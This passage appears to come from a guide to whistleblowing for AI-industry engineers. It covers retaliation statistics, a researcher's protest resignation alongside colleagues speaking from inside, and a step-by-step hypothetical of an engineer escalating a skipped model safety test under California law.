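| Harm to career | 43–57% |
| Benefit to career | 17–30% |
| Death threats | 13–23% |

Half of the whistleblowers first reported the problem inside their organisation, but at least 83% made their final report to someone outside. Many probably went further than they had planned. An engineer who writes an internal note should decide in advance how far she is willing to go if nobody answers.

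These figures can't predict what will happen to an AI engineer. Every case in the sample was famous and eventually exposed something. Retaliation makes a better story, so the lists may overrepresent it, and they leave out people who failed and lost their jobs unnoticed. Only four of the 30 tried to stay anonymous, and two of them were later identified. Beri and Baker add that the AI industry is small and its members socialize with each other, which could make the consequences of reporting worse. But skilled AI engineers can usually find new work more easily than nuclear inspectors can.

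An anonymous report is harder to trace if several people had access to the same information. If only two people could have seen a log, someone who reports its contents anonymously has very little protection.

### Leaving or speaking from inside

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation on 7 September 2026, after three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought that OpenAI's staff had not fully absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed any competitor would be less careful.

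Two senior colleagues then publicly confirmed some of what he said, without resigning. According to Nolan, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%. He added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on course to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, said that more senior employees tended to be more worried. He stressed that he was speaking for himself.

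Coxon's departure drew attention that another critical post from a current employee might not have. But people who leave in protest are easy to dismiss as bitter, and they soon lose touch with what the company is doing. Hubinger and Marks made that dismissal much harder because they still had jobs to lose and knew the company's safety research from the inside. They can also speak again when something changes. Outsiders may reasonably ask why they stay if the danger is so great, and a salary and shares are one possible answer.

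The two approaches worked better together than either would have alone. Coxon's colleagues might not have spoken that week without him, and by speaking they made his claims more than one man's opinion. It is unclear whether any of this changed a decision. Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown five days later, but he had other reasons that had been building for months.

In Nolan's account, none of the three revealed a secret document or a specific breach of the law. They gave their judgement of a largely public situation, which carries less legal risk than disclosing a hidden fault but also gives a regulator nothing to investigate. Employees whose company tolerates such candour can probably do more by staying and speaking openly. If the company would fire them for it, they have to choose between silence and leaving. It helps to have agreed with the company beforehand, as Carlsmith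 did with Anthropic, on what they may publish without permission.

An engineer who thinks their own work on scaling up models is reckless doesn't make it safer by criticising it in public while continuing to do it.

### One concern, step by step

Suppose an engineer maintains the computing clusters at a large frontier company in California. In its published safety plan, the company says it will test every new model for hacking ability before employees use it widely. Her logs show that 400 people have been using a new model for nine days, and she can't find any sign of the test.

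She starts with a question at the weekly release review. The release manager says that an earlier version passed and that the plan allows the company to reuse the result if a model has changed only slightly. She checks whether this exception applies. The plan defines a slight change as less than 5% extra training, and her logs show 11%.

| Day | What she does | What would end the matter |
|---|---|---|
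| 1 | Asks whether the test has run | A valid result for this version |
| 3 | Writes to the head of releases, quoting the plan and the 11% | The company restricts access and runs the test |
| 8 | Sends a joint note to a vice-president with two colleagues who have seen the same logs | The same, or a written explanation of why 11% is acceptable |
| 10 | Refuses to give 300 more employees access, and offers to help set up the test instead | Her manager delays the expansion |
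| 15 | Sees a lawyer, then reports to the attorney general | An investigation, or good evidence that she was wrong |

The matter would most likely end on day 3, since the head of releases has little reason to risk a penalty to save the two days the test takes. Even if he ignores the written note, it matters because it records what she believed and when, before anyone had a reason to punish her.

By day 10 her legal position is fairly good. She isn't a covered employee, because her job is to keep machines running. But the law requires the company to follow its published plan, so she is reporting a suspected breach of the law, and section 1102.5 applies as long as her belief is reasonable. It also helps her if she refuses to widen access, though her lawyer may doubt whether giving someone access counts as taking part in the breach. She would be wise to see the lawyer before day 10.

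If the plan had never promised a test, the danger would be the same, and she could still ask the question and write the note. But neither Californian law would protect her if the company then fired her, because she would be reporting a danger rather than a breach. Her best option would be to take the logs to a colleague on the risk team, who is a covered employee and could report the danger himself if he judged it specific and substantial enough. One missed test might not meet that standard, and then they could only try to persuade their managers.

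She doesn't go to the press on day 15. The attorney general has only just received her report, and publishing the logs would break her confidentiality agreement and might help attackers learn which model nobody has tested. She sets a date three months away to decide what to do if nothing has happened. In the meantime she builds up six months of savings and asks her lawyer what she would have to sign if she left.
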